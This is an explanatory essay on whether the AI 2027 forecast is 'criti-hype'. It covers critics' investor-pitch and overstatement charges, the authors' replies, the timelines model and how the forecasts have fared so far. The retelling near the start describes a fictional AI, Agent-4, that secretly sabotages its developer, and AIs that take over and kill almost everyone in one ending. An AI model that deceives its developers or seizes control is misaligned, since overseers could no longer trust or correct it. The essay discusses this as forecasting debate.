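# The "criti-hype" objection to the AI 2027 scenario and its authors' replies

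## What AI 2027 says and what "criti-hype" means

### The scenario

*AI 2027* forecasts the near future of artificial intelligence as a month-by-month story. Daniel Kokotajlo, Scott Alexander, Thomas Larsen, Eli Lifland and Romeo Dean published it on 3 April 2025 through the AI Futures Project, a nonprofit that Kokotajlo founded after leaving OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT. Alexander, a blogger, joined as a volunteer and rewrote the team's material to make it readable.

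The story follows OpenBrain, a fictional company that leads the American AI industry and uses its best systems to do AI research. In late 2025 it finishes Agent-1, which soon speeds up the company's progress on algorithms by 50%. Agent-2 triples the pace in January 2027, and China steals it a month later. Agent-3 follows in March and is a "superhuman coder", meaning it can do the work of the best human programmers at an AI company, faster and more cheaply. By September OpenBrain is running 300,000 copies of Agent-4, each better at AI research than any person, and making a year's worth of progress every week. Agent-4 is also misaligned. Training has left it with goals OpenBrain didn't intend, and it secretly works against the company.

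OpenBrain's researchers find signs of sabotage, a whistleblower leaks their memo to the *New York Times*, and a committee of executives and government officials must decide whether to keep using Agent-4. In the "race" ending, the committee votes 6–4 to continue, AI systems gradually take over the government and the economy, and in 2030 they kill almost everyone. In the "slowdown" ending, it votes 6–4 against. Researchers shut Agent-4 down and build successors whose reasoning they can read, and humans stay in control, though at first that control rests with a committee of about ten to twenty people.

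The title suggests more confidence about the date than the authors had. In a note of 22 November 2025 on the *AI 2027* website, they explained that 2027 had been their mode, or single most likely year, for human-level AI, and that their medians were somewhat later. A forecaster's median is the year by which they think the event is as likely as not to have happened. It can be later than the mode because the event could come many years late but only a little early. The April 2025 text, which Manuel reposted on the Effective Altruism Forum, already gave the authors' medians for a superhuman coder as 2028 to 2030 and their modes as 2027 to 2028. In his launch post on Astral Codex Ten, *Introducing AI 2027*, Alexander wrote that Kokotajlo's median for the intelligence explosion, the very fast progress that follows once AI does AI research, had moved from 2027 to 2028 while the team was writing.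 Alexander called the result something like "an 80th percentile fast scenario", and gave as one reason for keeping the year that "it would be annoying to change". Critics therefore overstate the forecast if they report without qualification that the authors expected superintelligence in 2027, but they have a point if they complain that the authors put the faster number in the title.

The PDF edition of AI 2027 opens with the chief executives of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic all predicting artificial general intelligence within five years. Kokotajlo and colleagues urge the reader not to dismiss this as "just hype", and add, "We have no desire to hype AI ourselves". One line of criticism holds that it hardly matters whether they want to hype AI.

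### Criti-hype

Lee Vinsel, a professor of science, technology and society at Virginia Tech, introduced the word "criti-hype" in a 2021 essay. He describes it as criticism that "both feeds and feeds on hype" (quoted in Belshaw, *Criti-hype, a term I find both absurd and ugly-cute, like a pug*). *To Be, Or Not To Be?* (Sharma, 2024), a paper on AI regulation in the United States, similarly defines it as criticism that "both needs and feeds the hype of the technologies it critiques". Hype here means claims about a technology's power that go beyond the evidence and help to sell it. The writers Vinsel has in mind start from the promises of entrepreneurs and their press offices, "retain the picture of extraordinary change", and replace the benefits with dangers.

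The definition requires that a critic borrow an inflated claim and make it more believable by repeating it. Sharma's main example meets both conditions. The paper is about "Impossible AI", systems that are supposed to do something no system could do, and one of its cases is software that is supposed to read emotions from faces. Researchers have repeatedly rejected the underlying theory that a given feeling produces the same expression everywhere. In 2021 Senator Jeff Merkley nevertheless warned that governments could use emotion recognition to pick dissidents out of a crowd with great accuracy. Sharma points out that this fear might lead to a ban on the software at protests, which would not help people who face it in a job application or an ordinary criminal investigation, and that a senator would have vouched for the product. Sharma infers that last effect without measuring it, so it is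 best treated as a plausible risk.

Sharma explains the mistake using David Brock's distinction between "wishful worries" and "actual agonies". Bareis, Ackerl and Heil (2026), in *AI going rogue?*, quote Brock's description of wishful worries as "problems that it would be nice to have". Fear of a perfect emotion detector is a wishful worry because it assumes that somebody can build one. An applicant rejected by a faulty detector suffers an actual agony. Sharma thinks campaigners in Europe got this right. Early drafts of the EU's AI Act concentrated on mass emotional manipulation, but advocacy groups drew attention back to the harms that existing products were causing. The final Act banned emotion detection at work and in education, with an exemption for criminal investigations.

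### Facebook's mind-control ray

The best-known use of the word concerns advertising. In a September 2021 column on his site Pluralistic, the writer Cory Doctorow took up Vinsel's term for criticism that accepts its subjects' "claims to genius at face value". He applied it to the popular story that Facebook uses machine learning to brainwash people, first into buying things and then into believing conspiracy theories. Doctorow thinks Facebook is terrible for other reasons. He objects to this story because Facebook tells a version of it too, so critics who warn the public about it are repeating the company's sales pitch. Advertisers will pay more for ads that can control people's minds, and investors will pay more for a company that sells them. Belshaw reports that Doctorow calls the product a "mind-control ray" that Mark Zuckerberg keeps pitching to investors.

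Doctorow gives two reasons to think the claim is inflated. The weaker one is that the companies are generally dishonest. In a later Pluralistic column, he notes that Google and Facebook lie about how many ads they show, who sees them and how much money changes hands, and he finds it odd to conclude that they tell the truth only when they say their ads work. This is a reason for suspicion, but companies that lie habitually can still have a product that works. The stronger reason is experimental evidence. Columbia Journalism Review's *How can we fight back against surveillance capitalism* recounts his use of a 2010 study in which Facebook tried to get its users to vote by offering them an "I Voted" sticker. The effect was below 0.5 percent. An effect of half a percent across a huge number of users could still matter in a close election, so the study does not rule out influence, but it is strong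 evidence against mind control.

The error also affects policy. Doctorow argues that the real danger is monopoly. The companies force people to use their app stores, dominate their search results, lock their friendships inside closed platforms, and spend the profits on lobbying against any law that would open those platforms. A legislator who believes in the mind-control ray will try to regulate persuasion and may leave these practices alone.

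### What the word does not cover

The definition of criti-hype doesn't require bad faith or payment. Merkley was not selling emotion detectors, and most people who feared Facebook's algorithms owned no stake in them. Vinsel does mention money: academics have won grants since the 1990s for studying the ethics of one "emerging technology" after another. Belshaw suggests another incentive, because on platforms that sort by attention, a thing has to be amazing or terrible for anyone to notice it. Both are reasons to expect a lot of criti-hype, but a critic with no grant and no audience can also commit it. Vinsel's tone somewhat hides this, because his insults imply insincerity. He calls the academics "professional concern trolls" and says that "hype-o-crit", the alternative term he discarded, is often more accurate.

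Ordinary promotion differs from criti-hype in who is speaking. When a company boasts of its product, the audience knows to discount the boast. A critic gets no such discount, which is why the endorsement is worth having. (Warnings that AI companies issue about their own products sit awkwardly between the two.)

People more often confuse criti-hype with the complaint that talk of future risks distracts from present harms. Bareis and colleagues describe critics who hold that the debate about losing control of AI uses up intellectual, regulatory and material resources, which they would rather use to address Big Tech's monopoly power or the policing of vulnerable groups. If every forecast in AI 2027 were sound, the charge of criti-hype would fail, but this complaint about priorities could still be right, since someone might accept the forecasts and still put present victims first.

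Vinsel has made both complaints, which may be one reason people conflate them. Neil Selwyn, a professor of education at Monash University, summarises a 2024 essay of Vinsel's in NEPC's *Start Where the Pain Is*. In the essay, Vinsel urges researchers who say they care about suffering to start from actual suffering and stop picking their topics from lists of "barely existing" technologies. That is the argument about priorities. Selwyn then adds that sustained attention to such technologies perpetuates the hype, "albeit in dystopian rather than utopian tones", which is criti-hype. His examples are emotion-detection AI and EEG bands (which record brain activity) for classrooms, and hardly any school uses either. Both complaints hold for products that hardly anyone uses, so there is little need to separate them, but they need separating for a technology that more than a billion people use.

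### When the company's claim is true

Suppose a manufacturer advertises that one spraying of its pesticide kills every insect in a field, and an ecologist repeats the claim to warn the public that bees will die too. The warning gives the claim a scientist's authority, and some farmers will buy the pesticide because of it. If the pesticide barely works, the warning is criti-hype because it spreads the manufacturer's exaggeration. If the pesticide works as advertised, the warning is correct, and the extra sales are an unwelcome side effect.

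Agreement between a critic and a company therefore doesn't show whether a claim is inflated. Someone has to examine the technology. Sharma's examples make this look easier than it usually is, because the paper deliberately chooses systems whose task is impossible, so simply describing them as doing that task overstates what they can do. A forecast is harder to judge. In April 2025 nobody could check whether an AI would outdo every human researcher in September 2027, but people could check whether the evidence at the time supported the authors' odds. Later events are some evidence of whether a claim was inflated, but they don't settle the question, because a poorly supported forecast can come true by luck and a careful one can turn out wrong. Doctorow's phrase "at face value" also suggests that the fault lies in accepting the seller's claims without checking them.

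For Bareis and colleagues, the decisive issue for regulators is whether existential risks from AI are wishful worries, in Brock's sense, or plausible futures, however distant. In 81 peer-reviewed papers they found "bold yet often unsubstantiated claims". But they ran their search in September 2024, before AI 2027 appeared, and excluded blogs, books and other work without peer review, so their finding does not automatically apply to AI 2027, which came with its own forecasting models and supplements.

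### The objection to AI 2027

The sceptical side has had little systematic treatment either. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) observes that the media cover criticism of the focus on existential risk quite extensively, but hardly any scholarly work develops it rigorously. The objection to AI 2027 appears mostly in blogs, newsletters and podcasts, and most of the critics who make it do not use Vinsel's word. Before AI 2027 existed, Vice's technology desk, Motherboard, applied the word to talk of AI doom in a podcast about Vinsel's essay, remarking, "that's what people tell you when they're selling something". No critic seems to have applied it to AI 2027 by name. The linguist Emily Bender (2025) comes close in *AI Doomerist Fandoms and Why We Call it Fan Fiction*, where she counts the scenario among the "hype artifacts" that she and her podcast co-host criticise.

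These critics make three separate claims. One is that the authors, like the labs (the companies that build the most capable AI models), have an interest in making AI look powerful, or that they have absorbed the labs' outlook without noticing. The writer SE Gyges, who reads the scenario as an investor pitch for OpenAI, argues in *SE Gyges response to AI 2027* that a person can leave the company over safety and still keep most of its assumptions. In 2021, Doctorow mocked a similar figure, the "high-tech sorcerer" who never denies having magical powers and only promises to use them for good.

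Another claim is that the scenario overstates what AI can do, or will soon be able to do. This claim is central to Bender's criticism.

The remaining claim is that the warning benefits the labs, whatever its authors want. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus makes a version of this claim in *How AGI-is-nigh doomers own-goaled humanity* (2026), where he writes that forecasts of doom whetted the appetite of American officials such as Pete Hegseth.

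To count as criti-hype in the strict sense, a warning must overstate the technology and make the labs' own story more credible, whatever its authors' motives. If AI 2027 does not overstate AI, the term does not apply to it, though the labs might still benefit from the warning.

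## Whether AI 2027 is a sales pitch for OpenAI

The pseudonymous writer SE Gyges published a long critique of AI 2027 in August 2025. Most of it concerns technical details, but Gyges starts with credibility because that objection is simpler. Gyges writes that readers should usually judge a message apart from its messenger, but that they are right to ignore an email from a Nigerian prince, and that sincere enthusiasts can be unreliable too. The essay then argues that AI 2027 is OpenAI's pitch to investors, retold by people who don't recognise it as a pitch.

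### The investor-pitch argument

The argument starts from OpenAI's finances. By Gyges's figures, the company took in $3.7 billion in 2024, spent about $9 billion, and expected to lose $8 billion in 2025. At that rate of loss, the $40 billion it was trying to raise would last five years, and its existing cash of about $10 billion would last another year or so. But OpenAI also owed Microsoft 20% of its revenue and had made large commitments to data centres, so Gyges concludes that it would run out of money in under five years unless something changed.

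Gyges doubts that OpenAI could become profitable through ordinary sales. Competitors offer similar products at similar prices, so OpenAI can't charge much more, and it would fall behind if it cut research or data centres. Investors who keep paying must therefore expect future research to earn vastly more than anything the company sells now. In *AI 2027*, by Kokotajlo and colleagues, this happens to a company called OpenBrain. Its revenue for 2026 is $35 billion, while its computing costs alone are $40 billion. By October 2027 its revenue is running at $191 billion a year, and the company is worth $8 trillion. Gyges says that anyone trying to raise $40 billion for OpenAI could simply read the scenario aloud.

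The weak step is Gyges's claim that OpenAI will probably fail if AI 2027 is not roughly true. The company could survive by selling far more of an ordinary product, or by persuading investors to fund another round, as it had done before. Its finances do support the narrower conclusion that in 2025 OpenAI stood to gain a great deal of money if investors believed a story like AI 2027.

The race ending is odd for a sales pitch because nearly everyone dies, including the shareholders. Gyges explains this by comparing the AI world to a religious movement. OpenAI grew out of a community that feared advanced AI, and Gyges says it gradually redefined "safe" to mean polite enough to sell and more advanced than the competition. People who leave a religion tend to keep most of its beliefs and dispute particular doctrines. Gyges reads the scenario's grim ending as this kind of dispute, from an author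 who still accepts OpenAI's account of where AI is going.

Gyges rejects the idea that Kokotajlo is deliberately promoting OpenAI, but argues that he is probably "completely unable to see outside their narrative". The essay calls the authors "probably well-intentioned", and Gyges does not accuse anyone of taking money. In a follow-up, Gyges added that it would take a lot of evidence to cast doubt on Kokotajlo's sincerity.

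### OpenBrain and OpenAI

The sales-pitch reading treats OpenBrain as OpenAI under another name. Kokotajlo and colleagues write that they invented the company "to avoid singling out any one existing company", and they place its competitors three to nine months behind. Gyges rejects the disclaimer and says a lead of that size is almost impossible to prove or disprove, which makes it convenient for raising money. Gyges also argues that OpenBrain can't be based on Google DeepMind, because Google has plenty of cash and wouldn't need to sell a system it considered dangerous. The slowdown ending also favors OpenBrain. The president uses the Defense Production Act, a law that lets the government direct private industry, to shut down the AI projects of five trailing American companies and sell most of their computing power to OpenBrain.

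One defender, who annotated Gyges's essay passage by passage, replied that the plot would work with a different company in the lead. In their first round-up of reactions to *AI 2027*, the authors answered a friendlier critic, Max Harms, with a reason for having a single leader that someone with no attachment to OpenAI could accept. They argued that most industries have a technological leader, and that an intelligence explosion would turn even a few months' head start into a large gap in ability.

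Gyges also withdrew one example, writing "My mistake" after the defender pointed out a misreading. The essay had taken the 50% speed-up of early 2026 to mean that OpenBrain improves its algorithms 50% faster than its competitors. The authors meant 50% faster than OpenBrain would without AI assistants, although they add that the company also outpaces its competitors.

The scenario's fictional lab still clearly resembles OpenAI. Kokotajlo and colleagues list "experience at OpenAI" among what informed their forecast, and according to the AI Futures Project, Kokotajlo worked on scenario planning there. Someone who knows one lab from the inside will probably draw on it when inventing another. This can explain the resemblance even if he had no wish to help OpenAI, but he may also have adopted some of the company's assumptions.

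### What the authors have said

The authors write in the scenario's fourth footnote that some people mix prediction and recommendation because they hope to make their prophecy come true. They insist that they are not doing this, and add that "we hope that what we depict does not come to pass". Gyges's annotator cites the footnote against the investor-pitch argument, but it is a reply to a different accusation, that the authors want their forecast to come true. It doesn't rule out the investor-pitch argument, since someone can dread an outcome and still expect it mainly because his former colleagues did.

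Kokotajlo came closer to addressing this charge in an interview with 80,000 Hours, a nonprofit that gives career advice. He said the lab leaders' talk of superintelligence "might in fact be a lot of marketing hype", but that many researchers at the companies believe it, as do many people outside them, including himself. He wrote AI 2027 partly to "wake up the world" to what people at these companies are building and how they expect it to go. He added that the scenario seems less wild to people who work at Anthropic, OpenAI or DeepMind, because many of them expect something like it.

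Here Kokotajlo defends the researchers' sincerity and his own, but he also concedes the overlap in outlook that Gyges complains about. He thinks the public needs to know about that overlap, while Gyges sees it as a sign that OpenAI's story has spread well beyond OpenAI.

Kokotajlo responded briefly to Gyges's essay in an online discussion, writing that he had read a few pages and found nothing that seemed good to him. When another reader praised the second half, he said some of its points sounded reasonable, and he later said he disagreed with most of Gyges's critiques. He was ill that week, and he encouraged the annotator to publish a rebuttal as a personal opinion that he had not endorsed. The annotations are therefore a reader's argument, not the authors' reply.

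Kokotajlo did speak for the authors about the scenario's portrayal of the Trump administration, which the reader had found strangely flattering. He answered that the scenario depicts a "bumbling government being captured and bowled over by corporate lobbyists and CEOs", and apologised that this had not come through. If that is right, the authors meant their portrayal of OpenBrain's political success as criticism, and both critics and sympathetic readers missed it.

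The authors wrote their round-up of reactions a few weeks after publication, well before Gyges's essay. It answered objections about research bottlenecks, China, tariffs and their forecasting model, but did not address the sales-pitch charge. They have denied wanting to promote AI, but they do not seem to have responded at length to the suggestion that they absorbed a lab's way of thinking.

### Kokotajlo's departure and his equity

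Defenders rely heavily on how Kokotajlo left OpenAI in 2024. In his biography on the AI Futures Project blog, he writes that he quit because he had lost confidence that the company would behave responsibly around the time of artificial general intelligence (AGI). OpenAI's exit agreement required departing staff not to criticise the company. As *Non-Disparagement Canaries for OpenAI* recounts, the company threatened to take back equity that employees had already earned, or make it unsellable, if they refused to sign. Those who signed became liable, without limit, for any harm they later did to OpenAI's finances or reputation.

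Kokotajlo refused to sign. He estimated that the equity, worth about $2 million according to press accounts, made up at least 85% of his family's net worth. The confidentiality terms he had accepted on joining still limited what he could say.

Kokotajlo was prepared to give up equity worth millions, but he kept it, contrary to some accounts. When the agreements became public in May 2024, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the company had never clawed back vested equity and would not do so, and Kokotajlo confirmed that he still had his.

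Gyges thinks Kokotajlo probably still owns OpenAI stock or options, but it is unclear whether he does. If so, he would need OpenAI's written consent to sell or transfer them (OpenAI, 2025), and he would gain if investors came to believe in an $8 trillion OpenBrain. Gyges calls this possible financial interest "incredibly weak evidence" compared with Kokotajlo's history at the company, and that seems right. Kokotajlo put most of his family's wealth at risk to be free to criticise OpenAI, so he is unlikely to distort a forecast to raise the value of its shares. Taking that risk is also good evidence that he means what he says, which Gyges already accepts.

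### Who pays for the AI Futures Project

Gyges also suspected that if Kokotajlo's organisation took on contract work, it would be for OpenAI or about it. The group's published finances show no sign of this. On a fundraising page, the AI Futures Project (2025) reported a $1.44 million grant from the Survival and Flourishing Fund and $3.05 million from private donors. In December 2026 its website listed the same fund and one "major individual donor" as its main sources, with the rest coming from smaller charitable donations and grants. However, team members gave a talk at OpenAI soon after AI 2027 came out, and the group offers tabletop exercises, a kind of war game, to AI companies and policymakers.

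The group has an indirect financial link to an AI lab through the Survival and Flourishing Fund, whose main backer, the Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn, was an early investor in Anthropic. But an Anthropic shareholder has little reason to pay for a story in which OpenBrain wins and the government shuts down its American competitors. The group doesn't name its major individual donor, so outsiders can't check that person's interests.

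Gyges suspected that Peter Thiel, an early backer of OpenAI, was the sole or primary funder of the scenario because it mentions him by name. The passage gives Thiel a flying car, which is most likely a joke about his well-known complaint that people had wanted flying cars and got 140 characters. The grant from the Survival and Flourishing Fund means he was not the sole funder, and a joke about him would not be evidence that he was the primary one.

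The group's policy proposals are better evidence of its interests than its donors are. AI 2040, the AI Futures Project's second major publication, calls on the United States and China to delay superintelligence until 2040, make all AI research public, and allow dozens of companies to catch up with the leaders. Under that plan, OpenAI's investors would lose the advantage they are paying for. In 2025, Gyges described Kokotajlo's dispute with the company as "jockeying for minor changes to OpenAI's bureaucracy", but that description does not fit the later plan.

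### Whether he absorbed OpenAI's outlook

Neel Nanda, an AI safety researcher, gave the most forceful reply to Gyges. He wrote that most of the main authors had never worked at OpenAI or any similar lab, and that he knew from conversations at the time that Kokotajlo held broadly similar views before joining OpenAI. "Often people disagree with you because of actual reasons!" he complained. Nanda is not neutral, since he made what he called a token donation to the AI Futures Project, but he expects considerably slower progress than the scenario depicts.

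The public record partly supports him. Kokotajlo worked at two research organisations, AI Impacts and the Center on Long-Term Risk, before OpenAI. In August 2021 he published a forecast, *What 2026 Looks Like*, in which he predicted $100 million training runs and American controls on chip exports. OpenAI hired him a year later, according to Alexander's launch post on Astral Codex Ten. His belief in rapid AI progress therefore can't have come from OpenAI, and it may be part of why OpenAI hired him.

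But the 2021 forecast stopped at 2026. Alexander writes that Kokotajlo had promised a sequel on 2027 and beyond, but that it never appeared while he was at OpenAI, which limited what he could say in public. In the part of AI 2027 that Gyges finds least believable, one company automates its research and leaves the rest of the world behind. Kokotajlo published that part only after two years at OpenAI, which hoped to do something similar.

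Gyges concentrates on those two years. In the follow-up, Gyges accepts that Kokotajlo knew about self-improving AI long before 2022, but argues that he probably did not yet have such specific views about the technology and the business around it. A company that needs investors has reason to collect only the facts that favour its technology. It gives time and resources to staff whose projects look promising. After thousands of hours in that environment, Gyges argues, even a critical employee will have a skewed idea of which assumptions are reasonable. Kokotajlo's resignation in protest shows that he disagreed with OpenAI about something serious, but most of his information may still have come from the company.

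As an example, Gyges takes two measures the authors use to predict the superhuman coder. One is the length of the tasks AI systems can complete, as the evaluation group METR measures it, and the other is RE-Bench, a test of AI research skills. Gyges answers "maybe" to whether these are good measures, whether the trends will continue, and whether a system that tops them would speed up research much. OpenAI would like each answer to be yes, and Gyges thinks the authors assume it is. The annotator replied that the authors do not treat a top RE-Bench score as sufficient, and estimate how much longer it would take to get from there to a system that can do the real work.

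The mechanism Gyges describes is plausible and probably affects everyone who has worked at a lab, but it is hard to test because Gyges's standard for independence is so demanding. The annotator asked what a major disagreement with OpenAI would look like. Gyges answered that, on technical questions, it might be the view that language models are completely the wrong approach, or that any reasonable timeline is ten years or more. By that standard, nobody who expects powerful AI soon can count as having reached that view independently, however good their reasons.

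The argument is also harder to apply to Kokotajlo's co-authors. Larsen came from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and a policy group, Lifland from forecasting, Dean from Harvard and Alexander from blogging. Gyges replies that OpenAI sets the agenda for the whole industry and that its outlook probably has more believers outside the company than inside it. Gyges also admits that the criticism would be basically the same if Kokotajlo had never worked there. If so, his time at OpenAI adds little to the argument, which depends on how well the scenario's assumptions suit the company.

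### How much a motive can show

An expert's stake in a claim affects how much evidence his word provides. Suppose a reader gives a claim a 20% chance, which is odds of one to four, and an expert then asserts it. If the expert would do so 80% of the time when the claim is true and 20% of the time when it is false, his assertion multiplies the odds by four. The odds become even, and the reader should now give the claim a 50% chance. If the expert's stake is so large that he would assert the claim 80% of the time either way, his assertion provides no evidence and the reader should stay at 20%.

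Bias can therefore cancel the support that testimony gives a claim, but it doesn't count against the claim itself. The exception is when someone with a strong motive to produce good evidence fails to produce any, which is a reason for doubt. Gyges concedes that a biased source can be right, writing that people "can be correct for the wrong reasons". Elsewhere, however, Gyges treats AI 2027's resemblance to a funding pitch as a powerful reason to think its contents are false, which doesn't follow.

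The discount also applies less to arguments that readers can check. METR's measurements are equally good or bad whoever cites them. AI 2027 contains a lot of reasoning of this kind, but it also depends on judgement calls. Kokotajlo and colleagues call their task "impossible", and write that the advance they describe for 2027 could plausibly happen up to about five times faster or slower. On such questions readers largely rely on the authors' judgement, so it matters where the authors got their sense of what is normal. If researchers inside and outside the labs have learned from the same colleagues and documents, their agreement is weaker evidence than it would be if they had formed their views independently. This is a fair criticism of Kokotajlo's argument, in the 80,000 Hours interview, that many researchers believe it.

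Gyges's remaining argument is that the authors made every one of those judgement calls the way OpenAI would prefer, which is unlikely to have happened by chance. It would be unlikely if the questions were independent, but many of them are related. Someone who expects AI to automate research within a few years will, for that reason, also expect enormous revenues, intense competition for computing power and a growing advantage for whoever is ahead. That one expectation could explain the match with OpenAI's interests, whether or not it was reasonable.

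## Whether AI 2027 overstates what AI can do

If AI can already do what AI 2027 describes, or soon will, the charge of criti-hype fails, and where Kokotajlo got his expectations matters much less. The critics of 2025 disagreed about how wrong those expectations were. Emily Bender and Alex Hanna thought language models were the wrong kind of machine to do research at all. Gyges accepted that the models were useful, but thought the scenario exaggerated how good they were and how quickly they would improve.

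### Disguised fan fiction

Bender and Hanna (2025) dismissed the scenario as "just science fiction" in *AGI*, a podcast episode they recorded less than three weeks after AI 2027 came out. Bender objected in particular to a footnote in which AI 2027 declines to argue about whether AI systems truly understand anything and invites readers to substitute "behaves as if it understands". Bender, who calls language models "synthetic text extruding machines", thinks this avoids the issue, because it matters a great deal whether people believe the output or recognise it as synthetic text.

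In a newsletter that September, Emily Bender explained why she compares the scenario to fan fiction. Writers of fan fiction borrow a world someone else built, which their readers already know. She argues that AI 2027 borrows its world from the philosopher Nick Bostrom and like-minded thinkers, and makes sense only to readers who know that world's logic. She has nothing against fan fiction, but she calls AI 2027 "dishonest or disguised fan fiction" and a deliberate attempt to influence policymakers.

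Kokotajlo has said that the authors wanted to influence people. The word "disguised" is less fair, because AI 2027 calls itself a scenario and has two alternative endings. The comparison doesn't show that AI 2027 overstates anything, since a borrowed idea can be correct. Bender's view of language models is mainly about understanding. It would show an overstatement if it implied that the models can't do the work AI 2027 describes, but a program that runs is equally useful whether or not its author understood it.

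Her point is stronger where output is hard to check, since fluent text can pass for competence. On problems with checkable answers, the models have done far better than her description suggests. *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) reports that the best score on FrontierMath, a test of very hard mathematics problems, rose from 40% at the end of 2025 to 94% by September 2026. Todd adds that AI seems to have solved a Millennium Prize problem, one of the most famous open problems in mathematics, that month. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, the median estimate for when AI would do something like this was about 2054. *Six Problems With Talking About the “Ethical” or “Responsible” Use of “AI”* (Bender and Muldowney, 2026) still used the phrase "synthetic text extruding machines" in August 2026.

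Bender and Hanna declined to debate the scenario and said they would ridicule it instead, so the podcast contains few testable claims. Hanna did question the scenario's figures for computing power, because Microsoft and other companies already seemed to be cutting back on data centres. The authors later found that computing power had mostly grown as they forecast. However, their best guess in February 2026 was that no company had yet done a training run substantially larger than GPT-4.5's, which OpenAI had released a year earlier.

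### "Function more like employees"

Gyges's objections are easier to check. In AI 2027, the AIs of 2025 "function more like employees". Gyges replied that none of them did, except on the simplest tasks, because they needed far more supervision than any employee. By August 2025, Gyges considered this first real prediction to have failed. Gyges found the same fault throughout the text, arguing that AI 2027 describes an existing product as though it were much better than it is, or assumes that the missing improvement will be quick and fairly easy. In Gyges's view, each such phrase implies a little more openly that AI is as good as a person.

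Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, called the same passage "fairly accurate". They cited Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, which had passed $500 million in annualized revenue by September 2025. Those sales show that programmers found the product useful, but not that it worked like an employee.

Other evidence in the grading favours Gyges. In a randomised trial by METR, open-source developers took longer to complete tasks when allowed to use early-2025 AI tools. Lifland and Kokotajlo have also lowered their estimate of how much AI was speeding up AI research when they published the scenario. Their revised figure for the end of 2025 is about what they originally assumed for the start of the scenario. On this measure, they overstated what AI could already do, much as Gyges said.

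Gyges's claim about biological weapons has held up less well. Gyges found no evidence that language models were very useful for making them, or soon would be, but OpenAI and Anthropic both raised their ratings of their models' biological abilities in 2025. A determined sceptic could reply that the companies were rating their own products.

### The timelines model

AI 2027 supported its dates with a statistical model, which a computational physicist who writes as titotal critiqued. The model extrapolates the length of the software tasks that AI can complete, measured by how long they take a person. In one version, to which the forecasters gave roughly 40% of the weight, each doubling of that length takes 10% less time than the one before. If the first doubling takes 4.5 months, infinitely many doublings take only 45 months, so AI can do tasks of any length within four years, whatever length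 it starts from. A Reddit user changed the starting point from 15 minutes to 15 nanoseconds, and the most likely date for a superhuman coder was still mid-2026, though the median moved to 2035. Titotal found little evidence for this curve and noted that the model allowed for no uncertainty in the 10%. Lifland checked the critique for factual errors, accepted some of its points and agreed to change the write-up, but disagreed about method. His updated model treated the 10% as uncertain.

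The authors had already answered the Reddit user in their round-up of reactions to *AI 2027*. They admitted building the curve in a "quick-and-dirty" way and said they relied more on a second forecast, which estimated the gaps between doing well on benchmarks and doing real work. Lifland had never fully trusted the model. He recalled in August 2026 that its date for the superhuman coder had been December 2028, while his own median had been 2030. Critics could find the flaw because the authors had published their code and parameters, but a reader who saw only the graphs would have thought the dates better supported than they were.

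### Bets

The authors also invited sceptics to bet against them. Diego Basch bet $100 at even odds that no AI will reach the superhuman coder milestone by the end of 2028. Jan Kulveit bet that AI 2027 will prove less accurate than Kokotajlo's 2021 forecast, *What 2026 Looks Like*. If judges decide in April 2028 that AI 2027 is as accurate, the authors win $800. Otherwise they lose $100.

The authors profit on average from Kulveit's terms if their chance of winning is better than one in nine. Yet whoever wrote the round-up disagreed with Kokotajlo about the bet and said they were "basically giving money away to Jan". The remark is partly a joke, but it suggests at least one author expected AI 2027 to be the less accurate forecast. The sums are too small to show much confidence, but the bets commit the authors to dates on which other people will decide whether they were wrong.

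### The scenario's record so far

In February 2026 Lifland and Kokotajlo estimated that AI was advancing at about 65% of the scenario's pace. The group's *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), published in August, raised the estimate to between 70% and 90%. It projected that AI would automate programming by mid-2027 if progress continued at 75% of the scenario's pace. The forecasts below are among those that can already be compared with events.

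| Measure | AI 2027's forecast | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Best score on SWE-bench Verified, a programming test, in mid-2025 | 85% | 74.5% |
| Leading company's annualised revenue, end of 2025 | $18 billion | About $20 billion |
| Leading company's annualised revenue, September 2026 | $38 billion | About $65 billion |
| First AI company worth $500 billion | June 2025 | October 2025 |
| Leading American company's head start, late 2025 | 3–9 months | 0–2 months |
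| Gap between the best American and Chinese models, mid-2026 | About 6 months | About 4 months |
| China merges its leading AI projects | Mid-2026 | No sign of it by August 2026 |

The benchmark miss is larger than it looks because the best score was already 72% when the authors made the forecast. They expected it to rise 13 points, but it rose 2.5. They were also wrong about the leading company's head start, which Gyges had singled out as convenient for OpenAI's fundraising. They say their biggest error was their forecast of public worry about AI, which did not increase in the survey they chose.

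The overall percentages warrant some caution. The authors graded themselves, and for the August figure they dropped older predictions, including the mid-2025 benchmark scores, so part of the rise from 65% may come from that change. An average can also hide a low score on the measure that matters most. Second Thoughts, a newsletter, pointed out that the authors' own estimate of how much AI was speeding up research had reached only 17% of the predicted level, and that benchmark scores and data centres accounted for much of the 65%. One of the authors replied that revenue had since overtaken the forecast. Revenue is evidence that customers find AI useful, but it also depends on how many of its chips a company uses to serve them.

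Todd calls AI 2027 one of the most accurate forecasts, though he takes the 70–90% figure from its authors. His comparisons with other forecasters are more independent and show that most people expected too little. Superforecasters, who have the best record of predicting world events, thought OpenAI and Anthropic would together reach $90 billion in annualised revenue by the end of 2026, but the companies passed $100 billion in July. Most forecasters expected AI to manage three-hour software tasks with 80% reliability by the end of 2026, and it did so in April. Company leaders were slightly too optimistic. Todd finds that what they promised within six months usually took six to 18 months.

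This is awkward for the criti-hype objection, which assumes that a critic who repeats the companies' claims will badly overstate the technology. In this period, someone who believed the chief executives and added a year would have done better than someone who dismissed them. (Todd has some stake in this finding, since many readers had accused his own March 2025 essay of falling for their hype.)

Gyges also argued that the scenario needs many separate things to go as its authors expect, and that each failure makes the later events far less likely. The arithmetic is right if the steps are independent, since ten steps with a 90% chance each have only a 35% chance of all happening. In AXRP's interview *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), Lifland acknowledged that vaguer statements are more likely to be true, but said that working through a specific story is still useful. So far, the failed details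 have had little effect on the rest of the scenario. China did not merge its projects and the leading company's head start was smaller than the authors expected, but AI kept improving at close to the forecast pace.

### The November 2026 update

The authors' forecast dates moved later during 2025 and then earlier again. In the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Kokotajlo moved his median for an "automated coder" from late 2029 to mid-2028. A company that reached this milestone, which is slightly below the superhuman coder, would rather give up its human programmers than its AI ones.

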